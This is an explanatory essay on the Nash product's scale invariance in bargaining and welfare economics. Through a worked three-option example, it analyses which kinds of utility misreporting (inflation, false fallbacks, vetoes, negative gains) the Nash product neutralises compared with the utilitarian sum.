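# Scale invariance of the Nash product: which exaggerated preferences it neutralizes and which it does not

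## The Nash product, the utilitarian sum and what a report of utilities contains

The Nash product is a rule for making one decision from several people's preferences. Each person gives every option a number, called a utility, which is higher the more that person likes the option. The rule multiplies the numbers for each option and picks the option with the largest product. The mathematician John Nash derived it in 1950 while studying how two people bargain, and economists later adopted it as a measure of how well a group is doing. The best-known alternative is the utilitarian sum, which adds the numbers instead.

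Both rules use the utilities people report, and someone who knows the rule may misreport them. If the utilitarian sum places no limit on reports, a person can gain influence by reporting larger numbers. Under the Nash product, multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten has no effect on the ranking, because it multiplies every option's product by ten. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, considers this property, called scale invariance, a considerable advantage wherever utilities represent personal taste. A person can still lie about where zero lies, how many times better one option is than another, or which option is better. Whether those lies benefit them depends on the rule and the kind of decision.

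### What a utility number measures

In the weakest sense, a utility only ranks options. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 then describe the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300, so any sum or product of them would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The Nash product and the utilitarian sum both need utilities that also measure how far apart the options are.

Lotteries supply that measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that sends her to Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses. She takes the ticket if the chance of winning is high enough and Bangkok if it is low enough, and at some chance in between she is indifferent. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam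 to Cardiff on her utility scale. Bangkok's utility is then 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The second set of numbers is four times the first plus one, and both sets represent the same preferences.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has a utility function of this kind, and ranks lotteries by the average utility of their prizes, weighted by probability. The choices determine the function except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they can for temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit.

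That freedom does no harm when only one person is choosing, but it causes a problem when a rule has to combine several people's utilities. Two travellers may rank the three cities alike and both answer three quarters, even though the cities range from torment to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, because their choices would be identical, we cannot tell from them whether sending one traveller to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok produces more total satisfaction than the reverse.

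### From bargaining to social welfare

A collective utility function takes a list of utilities, one per person, and returns a single number for the group (Endriss, 2010, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*). The utilitarian sum adds the utilities. Endriss notes that it ignores fairness altogether, since it ranks an outcome worth 101 to one person and 0 to another above an outcome worth 50 to each. The Nash product multiplies the utilities, so it ranks the equal outcome higher, at 2,500 against 0.

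Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way and who must both consent. He gave each of them a lottery-based utility, whose zero and unit can be chosen freely. Every bargain has a baseline, which is what happens if the two do not cooperate, and Nash set both utilities to zero there. This leaves only the unit of each utility free to choose. From a short list of conditions on a rational agreement, Nash then derived that the two should settle on the outcome where the product of their utilities is largest.

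In Nash's worked example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. The solution is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9, a gain of 5. The product of the gains is 60 and their sum is 17. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would lower the product to 56 but raise the sum to 18. That trade therefore ranks higher by the utilitarian sum, although it leaves Jack with less.

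*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the general form of the rule, for any number of people. The rule subtracts each person's baseline utility from their utility for the option and multiplies the differences. Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read it. Nash offered it as a prediction of what bargainers will agree on, while others treat it as a recommendation of the sort an arbitrator might make. The difference matters a good deal for honesty. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, so nobody in his model has the chance to misstate them. An arbitrator usually has to ask people about their tastes, which gives them that chance.

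Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, later extended the product from bargains to societies. They replaced the failed negotiation with an "origin", one of the worst states for everyone, and proved that the product is the only social welfare function that meets their criteria of rationality. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, describe its use since May 2016 on Spliddit, a free website where people divide an inheritance or other goods by spreading 1,000 points over the items. They place the product between the sum and the rule of maximising the utility of whoever is worst off.

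The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a set of modest conditions for a collective ranking, including that no single person dictates it and that the ranking of two options depends only on how people rate those two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that no rule satisfies all of them for three or more options if everyone's zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. The sum avoids this result by assuming that one unit of utility means the same for everybody, and the product avoids it by letting the comparison of two options also depend on one further outcome, the baseline. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, use the product's approach to argue that the product of gains, with or without different weights for different people, is the natural measure when nothing makes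 utilities comparable. In their example, tripling one player's payoffs in a small game leaves both players' behaviour unchanged, but raises the ratio of the best achievable total to the total the players actually reach from 1.5 to 1.625. The corresponding ratio of products stays at 2.25.

Sometimes, though, the unit of utility is meaningful. *Rational Bargaining*, a paper from September 2026, gives the example of utilities that measure willingness to pay. If one person would pay 500 dollars for an item and another 50, the tenfold difference is relevant information that a scale-invariant rule discards. The paper therefore drops the invariance condition for such settings and arrives at the utilitarian sum, which there equals economic surplus. So the choice between the rules depends partly on whether the size of a person's numbers is informative. If it isn't, nothing is lost by ignoring it,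 but otherwise the Nash product protects against inflated numbers while also ignoring real differences in how much people have at stake.

### Ann and Ben

We can compare lies using an example in which Ann and Ben must choose one of three options, A, B or C. If they fail to choose, each gets a baseline utility of zero. Their true utilities are as follows.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
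| A | 10 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 42 | 13 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

When Ann and Ben report truthfully, both rules pick B. Ann prefers A and Ben prefers C, so each has a motive to lie.

Both rules select B, but the sum depends on differences in utility and the product on ratios. Moving from A to B lowers Ann's utility by 4 and raises Ben's by 5, so the sum rises by 1. The same move multiplies Ann's utility by 0.6 and Ben's by 3.5, so the product grows by a factor of 2.1, from 20 to 42. A gain of one unit adds the same amount to the sum whoever receives it, but it adds more to the product when it goes to the person with less. Under the product, Ben's utility of only 2 in option A therefore counts heavily against that option.

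Ratios of utilities are meaningful only once the zero point is fixed. In an example from Endriss, chocolate has a utility of 20, strawberries 8 and potatoes 2, so chocolate is worth 2.5 times as much as strawberries. If potatoes are set to zero instead, chocolate has 18 and strawberries 6, and the ratio becomes 3. The difference between chocolate and strawberries is 12 in both cases.

With the baseline fixed, the ratio of two utilities describes a preference between lotteries. Ann's 6 for B and 10 for A mean that she would be equally happy with B for certain and with a lottery that gives her A with probability 0.6 and the baseline otherwise. Her 1 for C means that a one-in-ten chance of A, with the baseline otherwise, would be as good to her as C. An observer could in principle check these claims by offering her the lotteries, but they would test only the ratios, not whether her top option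 should be scored 10 or 20.

### Four things a report can get wrong

Ann's report of 10, 6, 1 thus carries four separable pieces of content, and she can falsify each of them.

| Part of the report | A false version | What remains true |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scale | 20, 12, 2 | The ratios and the order |
| Zero point | 9.5, 5.5, 0.5 | The differences and the order |
| Ratios between options | 10, 3, 1 | The order |
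| Order of options | 10, 1, 6 | That A is best |

Doubling all of Ann's utilities, from 10, 6, 1 to 20, 12, 2, is uniform inflation. If the numbers come from her choices between lotteries, the doubled report is as accurate as the original. It is false if the numbers are dollars or if everyone has agreed on a common unit. The doubling changes the utilitarian sum in either case.

In the second row Ann subtracts half a unit from every option, as though the baseline were better for her than it is. She still reports her preferences over lotteries among A, B and C truthfully, and lies only about how these options compare with no agreement. The ratios are measured from the baseline, so they all change. A is now 1.73 times as good as B, up from 1.67, and 19 times as good as C, up from 10.

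In ratio distortion, shown in the third row, Ann keeps the order of the options but misstates how many times better one is than another. By reporting 3 for B, she claims that she would accept a chance of A as low as 30 per cent in its place. Shifting the zero also alters ratios, but it preserves every difference, whereas here Ann leaves the baseline where it is and changes only the position of B. In misranking, she reports a false order, in this case by calling C better than B.

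Moulin states that, among collective utility functions, only the utilitarian sum is unaffected by where each person puts their zero, and only the Nash product is unaffected by each person's scale. Choosing the product to stop people from inflating their numbers therefore means the result depends on their zeros, while choosing the sum to avoid disputes about the zero means it depends on their units. Both rules are affected by ratio distortion and misranking, which change both the ratios and the differences between a person's utilities.

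### Single choices and divisible outcomes

Ann and Ben must choose exactly one option from a list, with no mixing and no lottery. A divisible outcome can instead split a budget, a stock of goods or a probability among the options. Nash's theory deals with divisible outcomes, because he assumed that bargainers can always agree to a lottery over agreements. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who cannot agree on whether to go to the park or the cinema and toss a coin.

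The Nash product may fail to rank options when a group must choose only one, yet work when the group can divide time among them. In one of Moulin's examples, five colleagues must choose one of six music programmes for their office. No programme pleases both the first and fifth colleagues, and each of them has zero utility for a programme they dislike. All six products are therefore zero, and the rule cannot rank the programmes. If the colleagues can divide the day among stations, the product can be positive, and the rule can compare the divisions. Moulin shows that when each person likes exactly one station, maximizing the product gives each station a share of time proportional to its number of fans. With seven fans of one station and three of another, the split is 70 to 30, while maximizing the sum gives the majority's station the whole day.

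For Ann and Ben, truthful reports lead to B even if lotteries are available. Shifting a tenth of the probability from B to A would raise Ann's average utility from 6 to 6.4 and lower Ben's from 7 to 6.5, so the product would drop from 42 to 41.6. Caragiannis and colleagues describe the general pattern for divisible goods, in which moving away from the allocation with the highest product never gives the winners percentage gains that add up to more than the losers' percentage losses. Here Ann would gain 6.7 per cent and Ben would lose 7.1 per cent.

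Some practical cases lie in between. A Spliddit user wrote to the site about four brothers who had to share more than thirty pieces of furniture. The pieces can't be divided, and Caragiannis and colleagues consider lotteries hardly appropriate for a division that happens only once. The brothers therefore formally face a single choice, but thirty items can go to four people in more than a billion billion ways. With so many options, a slightly different report may move just one chair, much as it would move a few minutes of radio time. When there are only three options, a lie by Ann has no effect unless it changes the winner.

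## Why multiplying one person's utilities changes nothing

### Three proofs

If Ann multiplies all her utilities by a positive number k, the product for every option is also multiplied by k, because (k × Ann's utility) × Ben's utility equals k × (Ann's utility × Ben's utility). The ranking of the options therefore stays the same. This holds for any number of people, even if several inflate their utilities at once. If Ann multiplies by ten and Ben by three, every product grows thirtyfold. The factor must be positive because a negative one would reverse the ranking and zero would make every product zero.

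When the baseline is not zero, Ann has to multiply that too. Suppose she values the baseline at 2 and some option at 8, a gain of 6. Multiplying both by ten gives 20 and 80, a gain of 60, so the ten again factors out of the product. If she multiplied the option but left the baseline at 2, her gain would be 78, which is thirteen times her true gain. The multiple would be different for an option she valued differently, so she would have changed the ratios between her gains as well as their scale.

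Logarithms give a second proof. They turn multiplication into addition and preserve order, so ranking options by the product of positive utilities is the same as ranking them by a utilitarian sum of the utilities' logarithms. In natural logarithms, A scores 3.00, B 3.74 and C 2.30. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten adds 2.30 to every score, which gives 5.30, 6.04 and 4.61, so B still leads A by 0.74. Multiplying one person's utilities by any positive number likewise adds the same amount to every option's score, so the ranking never changes.

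The slope of the logarithm of u is 1/u, so a small change in someone's utility alters the score by roughly that change times a weight of 1/u, where u is their current utility. At option B, Ann's weight is 1/6 and Ben's is 1/7. Moving a tenth of the probability from B to A is a slight loss because Ann's gain of 0.4 counts for 0.067 and Ben's loss of 0.5 counts for 0.071. If Ann multiplies her utilities by ten, her gain becomes 4, but her weight drops to 1/60, so the gain still counts for 0.067. The utilitarian sum gives everyone a weight of 1 whatever utilities they report, so the same inflation turns a net loss of 0.1 into a net gain of 3.5.

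### Inflation under the utilitarian sum

Here are the totals for the three options when Ann tells the truth and when she multiplies everything by ten.

| Option | Product, truthful | Product, Ann × 10 | Sum, truthful | Sum, Ann × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 200 | 12 | 102 |
| B | 42 | 420 | 13 | 67 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 11 | 20 |

B wins under the product in both cases. Under the sum, the inflated report gives Ann her favourite, A, and raises her true utility from 6 to 10. A much smaller exaggeration would also have worked. If she multiplies her utilities by k, A scores 10k + 2 and B scores 6k + 7, so A wins whenever k is above 1.25.

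Ben can do the same. If Ann has multiplied by ten and Ben multiplies by 17, the sums are 134, 179 and 180, and his favourite, C, wins. Ann can then raise her factor again. A larger factor widens the gap she reports between A and every other option, and a large enough one outweighs Ben's current numbers. Ben can respond in the same way for C. So whatever the two report, at least one of them has a reason to revise, and whoever revises last gets their favourite. A normalized sum ends this particular contest by fixing the scale before adding.

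Kıbrıs gives an example with a divisible outcome. The European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The country's utility is t, the Union's is 1 − t, and both get zero if the talks fail. The Nash product is largest at a tariff of 0.5. If the Union declares a utility of 2(1 − t) instead, the tariff remains 0.5. The utilitarian sum is 1 at every tariff when both report truthfully, but the Union's doubled report makes it 2 − t, which is largest at a tariff of zero, the Union's best outcome.

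Some rules that lack scale invariance reward understatement rather than exaggeration. The egalitarian rule gives everyone the same gain over the baseline and makes that gain as large as possible. In the tariff example, it also starts at 0.5. If the Union doubles its reported utilities, the tariff rises to two thirds, because the Union now appears to need a smaller concession to reach the same gain. Halving them would lower the tariff to one third, so a negotiator under this rule would want to understate. Scale invariance removes the incentive to misreport in either of these ways.

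### The scale axiom in Nash's proof

In bargaining theory, scale invariance is an axiom, a condition that a rule for choosing agreements should meet. Kıbrıs's version covers addition as well as multiplication. If we multiply one person's utilities by any positive number, add any number to them, and do the same to that person's baseline, the rule must choose the same agreement as before. The Nash product satisfies this axiom because the added number cancels when we subtract the baseline.

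Nash did not list scale invariance among his numbered conditions in 1950. He built it into his set-up by treating any positive multiple of a utility function as an equally good description of the same person. Later authors made this a separate axiom alongside three others:

- Pareto optimality, meaning that no available agreement would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- Symmetry, meaning that two people in identical positions get equal utilities.
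- Contraction independence, meaning that if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still chosen.

Nash proved that only the product meets all of these conditions when the bargainers can use lotteries. We can follow his proof with Ann and Ben. Option B has the largest product, so we rescale to put it at (1, 1), dividing Ann's utilities by 6 and Ben's by 7. A is then at (1.67, 0.29) and C at (0.17, 1.43). The two utilities add up to 2 for B, 1.95 for A and 1.60 for C, so no lottery over the three can exceed 2.

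After this rescaling, no available point can have a total above 2. If one did, Ann and Ben could agree to a lottery that gave them that point with a small probability and B otherwise. For a small enough probability, the product of their average utilities would be above 1, which is impossible because B has the largest product.

Nash next imagined a larger set of agreements, a square that contains all the real ones, is symmetric between the two bargainers and has one side on the line where the utilities add up to 2. Within the square, symmetry requires equal utilities and Pareto optimality requires the highest equal utilities available, which are (1, 1), the utilities at B. Removing the imaginary agreements leaves B in place, so by contraction independence B is the solution to the rescaled problem. By scale invariance, B is still the solution when we multiply the utilities by 6 and 7 to return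 to the original problem.

The proof needs scale invariance to turn Ann and Ben's lopsided bargain into one that can be settled by symmetry. Scale invariance is also the only one of Nash's conditions that rules out the Nash product's main rival, the utilitarian sum. According to Kıbrıs, the sum is Pareto optimal, treats people alike and is contraction independent, although it sometimes produces ties.

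### Other rules that pass the test

Many other rules are also scale invariant, such as always giving one particular person the best available outcome, or never agreeing to anything. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (2010), a set of lecture slides, uses the second rule to show why Nash needed Pareto optimality. If we give up symmetry but keep the other axioms, we get weighted Nash products, which raise each person's gain to a fixed power before multiplying. Ann's inflation then still multiplies every option's product by the same factor, which is k raised to the power used for her gain.

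The most prominent rival is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky characterized in 1975. It gives everyone the same fraction, as large as possible, of the most they could each gain from any agreement that leaves nobody below the baseline. Inflation multiplies a person's gain and their maximum by the same factor, so the fraction does not change. Ann and Ben each have a maximum of 10. If they can use lotteries, the rule selects B with probability 8/9 and A with probability 1/9, which gives each of them 6.44. If Ann multiplies her utilities by ten, she gets 64.4 out of a possible 100 and the lottery stays the same. Maximizing the Nash product would still select B for certain, since B's product is 42 and the lottery's is about 41.5.

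Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with the requirement that new opportunities never hurt a person if they leave the other people's maximum gains unchanged. The Nash product violates this requirement. Someone worried only about inflated numbers has no reason to prefer either the Nash product or their rule, so the case for the product has to rest on its other properties.

### When invariance forces a product

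The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks an agreement from a set, and its choice between two agreements can depend on what else was available. There are far fewer possibilities if we want a ranking in which the comparison of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, found all the rankings of this kind that meet three conditions:

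- Ratio-scale invariance: multiplying each person's utilities by a positive number, possibly a different one for each person, does not change the ranking.
- Continuity: the ranking has no sudden jumps, so if one outcome is strictly better than another, small enough changes in utilities cannot reverse that.
- The weak Pareto principle: an outcome that is better for everyone ranks higher.

If utilities are never negative, the ranking must follow a weighted product, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. Some weights may be zero, so the ranking could depend on Ann's utility and not on Ben's. For positive utilities, the strong Pareto principle rules this out. It requires an outcome to rank higher if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, so everybody must have a positive weight. If we also require that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference, the weights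 must be equal, which gives the Nash product.

If utilities can be exactly zero, no ranking meets the strong version together with the other conditions. For example, if one person has zero in two outcomes and the other has 1 in the first and 2 in the second, the second outcome is better for one person and worse for nobody. But both products are zero, so the Nash product ranks the outcomes equally.

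If utilities can also be negative, Weymark and Tsui's conditions lead to dictatorship even with the weak Pareto principle. One person's utility settles every comparison, and the others' utilities do not count even when that person is indifferent. The Nash product does not work here because the product of two negative numbers is positive. It would rank an outcome with utilities of −2 and −3, whose product is 6, above one with utilities of 1 and 1.

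*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of the dictatorship result. The proof starts by comparing outcomes with the point where everyone has zero. Multiplying by positive numbers can turn a gain of 1 into a gain of 1,000 or of 0.001, but never into a loss, so these comparisons can depend on who gains and who loses but not on how much. For example, if a gain of 1 for Ann and a loss of 1 for Ben is better than zero for both, then a gain of 0.001 for Ann and a loss of 1,000 for Ben must be better as well.

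Such trades cannot all be worse than both people getting zero, whoever gains. If they were, a loss for one person alone would also be worse than both getting zero. By continuity, a loss of 1 for Ben alone would then be worse than some tiny loss for Ann alone, which would be worse than some even tinier loss for Ben alone. But rescaling Ben's utilities can shrink his loss of 1 to that even tinier loss, and then the first comparison contradicts the second. A similar argument shows that the trades cannot all be better than both getting zero. One person's gains must therefore outweigh any losses to the other, and Nebel extends this from comparisons with zero to all comparisons.

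The result does not apply to bargaining because every bargainer can refuse. The Nash product is maximized only over agreements that leave nobody below the baseline, so no gain is negative. Some public decisions leave people worse off than the baseline, so their gains are negative. This is one reason the choice of baseline is so contentious.

### Two defences of invariance

One argument for scale invariance is that the unit of a lottery-based utility can't be compared between people, so a decision that depends on the unit depends on notation. Even if nobody lies, one clerk could record Ann's preferences as 10, 6, 1 and another as 100, 60, 10. Maximizing the utilitarian sum would then select B with the first record and A with the second.

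The other argument for invariance is that it removes the reward for scaling up one's reported utilities. This argument holds even when the unit is meaningful. If Ann and Ben report in dollars, Ann gains nothing under the Nash product by multiplying all her figures by ten.

The economist Amartya Sen raised an objection to the argument from meaning in 1977. If everyone's utilities double, either everyone is twice as well off or the unit is half as large. A ranking should not depend on the unit, but it is much less obvious that it should stay the same when everyone's life gets better. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, turn this distinction into a formal theory. In their example, two people measure well-being in the same unit, and 25 is the lowest acceptable level. If both people reach that level in both options, the option with the higher sum wins.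 Otherwise the winner is the option whose worse-off person has more.

| Situation | Option x | Option y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original well-being and unit | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | x |
| Well-being halves, same unit | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | y |
| Well-being halves, unit halves too | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | y |

In the first row everyone is above 25, and x wins by 110 to 100. In the second, one person in x has fallen to 20, so y wins. The third row describes the same lives as the second in a unit half as large, so the lowest acceptable level becomes 50 and y should win again. But its numbers are identical to those in the first row, and a theory that uses only the numbers must pick the same winner in both. Such a theory therefore excludes this rule, even though the rule is coherent. The Nash product selects x in every row, by 2,800 to 2,500 or by 700 to 625, and can never give special protection to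 people below an acceptable level of this kind.

Morreau and Weymark propose attaching a description of the scale to every set of utilities and requiring invariance only when the numbers and the scale change together. We can then choose any ranking that meets our other conditions on one set of scales, and invariance only determines how to translate it to the others. Theorems such as the one Weymark had proved with Tsui lose much of their force, because invariance no longer limits which rankings we can choose on a given scale.

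Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, supposes that a dollar is worth 100 yen. Incomes of 100 and 500 yen are then the same as incomes of 1 and 5 dollars, but if we leave out the currencies, the Pareto principle ranks the first pair higher. A rule that gives extra weight to poverty can be applied to incomes in dollars, or to incomes in yen after dividing them by 100. It gives the same result either way, and it can still respond when people really become a hundred times richer.

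Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and drops the numbers, ranking outcomes directly by how good they are for each person. He describes a rule that gives each person a threshold on their own scale and counts how many people are above theirs. It breaks ties by following one person's interests and then, if necessary, the next person's. The rule never compares one person's well-being with another's, yet it violates the kind of invariance that economists usually derive from the absence of such comparisons. Nebel concludes that the arbitrariness of units cannot justify such invariance conditions, though he grants that a theory satisfying the principle behind them is preferable, other things being equal.

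I find this persuasive as a reply to the argument from meaning.

The proposed remedy works only if somebody knows which scale a person is using, so it does not refute the argument from incentives. An arbitrator who knew that Ann had switched to a unit a tenth of the size could divide her numbers by ten and recover the sums of 12, 13 and 11. But an arbitrator who receives a report of 100, 60 and 10 usually has no reliable way to tell which scale she used. Ann may have changed her unit, she may be exaggerating, or the decision may really matter ten times as much to her. Under the Nash product, the arbitrator does not need to find out which.

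That protection works against Ann if her report of 100, 60 and 10 is true, in a unit that she and Ben share. The options might be sites for a clinic, with Ann seriously ill and Ben in good health. If B is chosen over A, Ann loses 40 and Ben gains 5, but the Nash product selects B just as it would if she were exaggerating. She cannot use her utilities to show that the whole decision matters more to her than to Ben, even if an honest doctor reports them for her. There is also no limit to how much she can lose. If everything mattered a thousand times as much to Ann as in the original example, she would lose 4,000 under B and Ben would still gain only 5, and the product would still select B.

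## Claims about the zero point

### A better fallback

Ann does not benefit under the Nash product by multiplying her utilities, but the product measures gains from a baseline, and she may be able to lie about the baseline. Suppose she falsely tells Ben that she has another offer, worth 5 to her, if they fail to agree. Her utilities for A, B and C are still 10, 6 and 1, but her claimed gains are only 5, 1 and −4.

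| Option | Ann's claimed gain | Ben's gain | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| C | −4 | 10 | Ann would refuse | 6 |

Under the Nash product, A now wins by 10 to 7, and Ann's true utility rises from 6 to 10. The utilitarian sum still selects B by one point, as it did when she told the truth, because subtracting a constant from one person's utilities lowers every total by the same amount. Multiplying her utilities by a positive constant can change the utilitarian winner, but not the Nash winner, because every product changes by the same factor.

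The claimed fallback has to be large enough to change the outcome. If Ann claims a fallback of d, the product is 2(10 − d) for A and 7(6 − d) for B. A wins when 20 − 2d is more than 42 − 7d, so d must be above 4.4. A claim of 4 leaves B ahead by 14 to 12. If Ann claims more than 10, the talks fail because even A looks worse to her than her supposed offer, and she gets her real fallback of zero. Ben can lie in the same way, but his claim must be above 6.4. At 6.5, C beats B by 3.5 to 3.

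Kıbrıs notes that the utilitarian choice, which maximizes the sum of utilities, does not depend on the disagreement point, so it can leave somebody worse off than no agreement would. A bargainer who is free to refuse would then refuse. Restricting the choice to options that nobody finds worse than the baseline prevents this but makes lies about the fallback useful again. If Ann claims a fallback of 7, the restriction removes B and C, and A wins under the sum too. She now needs to claim a fallback above 6, her utility from the option she wants to block, whereas a claim of 4.4 was enough under the product.

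### Why a small gain carries more weight

Under the Nash product, a person's weight is 1 divided by their current gain. At option B, this is 1/6 for Ann if she is honest and 1/7 for Ben. If Ann claims a fallback of 5, her gain appears to be 1 and her weight rises to 1. Inflating her utilities would lower her weight, which would cancel the larger differences between her options. Claiming a higher fallback only subtracts a constant from her utilities, so the difference of 4 between A and B stays the same and nothing offsets her extra weight.

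Moving from A to B really reduces Ann's gain by 40 per cent, but with the false fallback it appears to reduce it by 80 per cent, from 5 to 1. The move therefore multiplies the product by 0.7, instead of 2.1 when she is honest.

Someone who seems to need the agreement badly loses influence. If Ann said that failure would be 11 units worse for her than it really is, her gains would be 21, 17 and 12, and the products would be 42, 119 and 120, so her least favourite option, C, would win. The lower she puts her baseline, the closer the ratios between her gains come to 1, until the products rank the options as Ben does. Under the Nash product, people therefore have a reason to play down how much they need a deal, as they do in ordinary haggling.

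An arbitrator can sometimes check a fallback by asking to see the rival offer. This shows whether the offer exists, but not how much Ann would like it compared with A or B, and she can still lie about other things. *Lying in negotiations*, a forum post on bargaining rules, considers a liar who knows the other side's utilities and faces an honest opponent. Under the Nash product, the liar can obtain any outcome that both sides prefer to disagreement by claiming utilities that make it the solution. According to the post, an objective disagreement point changes this very little.

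### Vetoes

If Ann reports a gain of zero for B, B's product is zero no matter how much Ben likes it or how many other people do too. By reporting gains of 10, 0 and 0 for A, B and C, she claims that B and C are no better for her than no agreement. The products become 20, 0 and 0, and A wins.

The power to block options is legitimate in a bargain, since either party can walk away. It is much harder to defend in a decision for a whole town, where a single resident could block every option but one.

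When several people use the veto, the rule may be unable to rank the options. If Ben replies with 0, 0, 10, for example, all three products are zero. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020), which deals with dividing goods, handles such cases with a convention from Caragiannis and colleagues that first maximizes the number of people with positive utility and then the product of those people's utilities. This is sensible when the zeros are honest. In one of the paper's examples, two people want only the same item, so one of them has to go without, but the convention still accounts for everyone else's utilities.

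The convention works badly when Ann and Ben report false zeros. According to their reports, A pleases only Ann, C pleases only Ben and B pleases nobody. B therefore comes last, although it would have won if both had been honest, and A and C tie at 10. Scale invariance also fails, because A's score is now Ann's utility alone and C's score is Ben's, so Ann can break the tie in A's favor by doubling her numbers.

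If Ann and Ben can use lotteries, the product of their reported utilities is largest when A and C each get a probability of one half. Ann's true average utility is then 5.5 and Ben's is 6. Both would have done better with B, which gives Ann 6 and Ben 7.

### Negative gains

Suppose a fourth option, D, would leave Ann and Ben each 8 units below the baseline. Its product would be 64, because the two minus signs cancel, so D would beat B, whose product is 42. With more people, the sign of the product depends on whether the number of people harmed is odd or even, which has nothing to do with how good the option is.

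In a bargain, the Nash rule excludes option D before multiplying gains, because it considers only options that leave nobody below the baseline. Shilov and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that everyone's gain is strictly positive. Weymark and Tsui's dictatorship theorem suggests that no better formula would remove the need for such a restriction.

The restriction makes exaggerated fallbacks risky. If Ann claims a fallback of 7 and Ben claims 8, no option satisfies both, so the talks fail and each gets a true utility of zero, although B was available. Without the restriction, the rule would pick B, which both say would harm them. Their claimed gains from B would both be −1, giving a product of 1, while A and C would have negative products.

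Some problems involve only burdens, so excluding every option with a negative utility would leave no options. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) studies how to divide items that may be chores, such as tasks or work shifts. It notes that the Nash product is not meaningful in that setting and instead uses leximin, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

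*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) multiplies the absolute values of the utilities and looks among the efficient divisions for critical points of this product, where a tiny change in the division leaves the product almost unchanged. Maximizing the product would be perverse because it grows as everyone suffers more. For example, suppose two people share ten hours of cleaning that both dislike equally. If one works h hours, the product of their burdens is h(10 − h). The product is zero when one person does all the work, and its critical point is where each works five hours and the product is 25.

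This repair does not always work. *Matching Markets with Chores* (2024) gives an example in which maximizing the product of burdens over the efficient allocations produces an unfair result. It shows that, for chores, neither this version nor the ordinary one can keep envy within a constant factor.

### An origin fixed for everyone

Nakamura and Kaneko measured everyone's gains from a single state they called the "origin", so individuals could not choose their own zero points. The origin is one of the worst states for everyone, so no option gives anyone a negative gain.

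A public origin also limits what Ann can say. She can't invent a private offer, but she can still understate how bad the origin would be for her. Since everyone knows that it is among the worst states, she can't credibly place it above her least favourite option, C. If the origin is the original baseline, C is worth 1 to her, so she can subtract at most 1 from each gain. Her gains become 9, 5 and 0, and B still wins with a Nash product of 35 to 18.

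Ann has more room to lie about her zero point if the origin is a catastrophe far below all three options. Suppose it lies 100 units below the original baseline for both of them. Ann's gains are then 110, 106 and 101, and Ben's are 102, 107 and 110. When both are honest, B beats A by 11,342 to 11,220. To get A, Ann has to subtract more than 24.4 from each of her gains, which is a larger lie than she needed with the original baseline, but she can subtract up to 101 before her claim contradicts the public facts.

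The position of the origin also affects people who report their preferences honestly. In Nash's barter example, the trade with gains of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack beats the one with gains of 14 and 4, by 60 to 56. If the origin were five units lower for both, the products would be 170 and 171, so the second trade would win and Bill would keep the ball. The assumption that the origin is "one of" the worst states leaves open which one to use, and that choice can change who gets what.

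Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, analysed Nakamura and Kaneko's derivation and questioned whether the resulting rule is acceptable. He objected that a minute, perhaps barely perceptible change for someone at a very low level of welfare may outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose one person's utility rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while ten others each drop from 100 to 94, a combined loss of 60 units. The gain doubles the product, and the losses multiply it by 0.94 ten times, or about 0.54, so the product still rises by about 8 per cent.

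Others count the same sensitivity in the product's favour. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) says that the product measures fairness because one person's very low utility strongly reduces it. With Nakamura and Kaneko's origin, a person near zero is also close to one of the worst possible states, and most people would give such a person some priority. Ng's objection still holds, because a unit of utility for a person at level u counts for 1/u, which grows without bound as u approaches zero. For someone close enough to zero, an imperceptible improvement therefore justifies almost any sacrifice by others.

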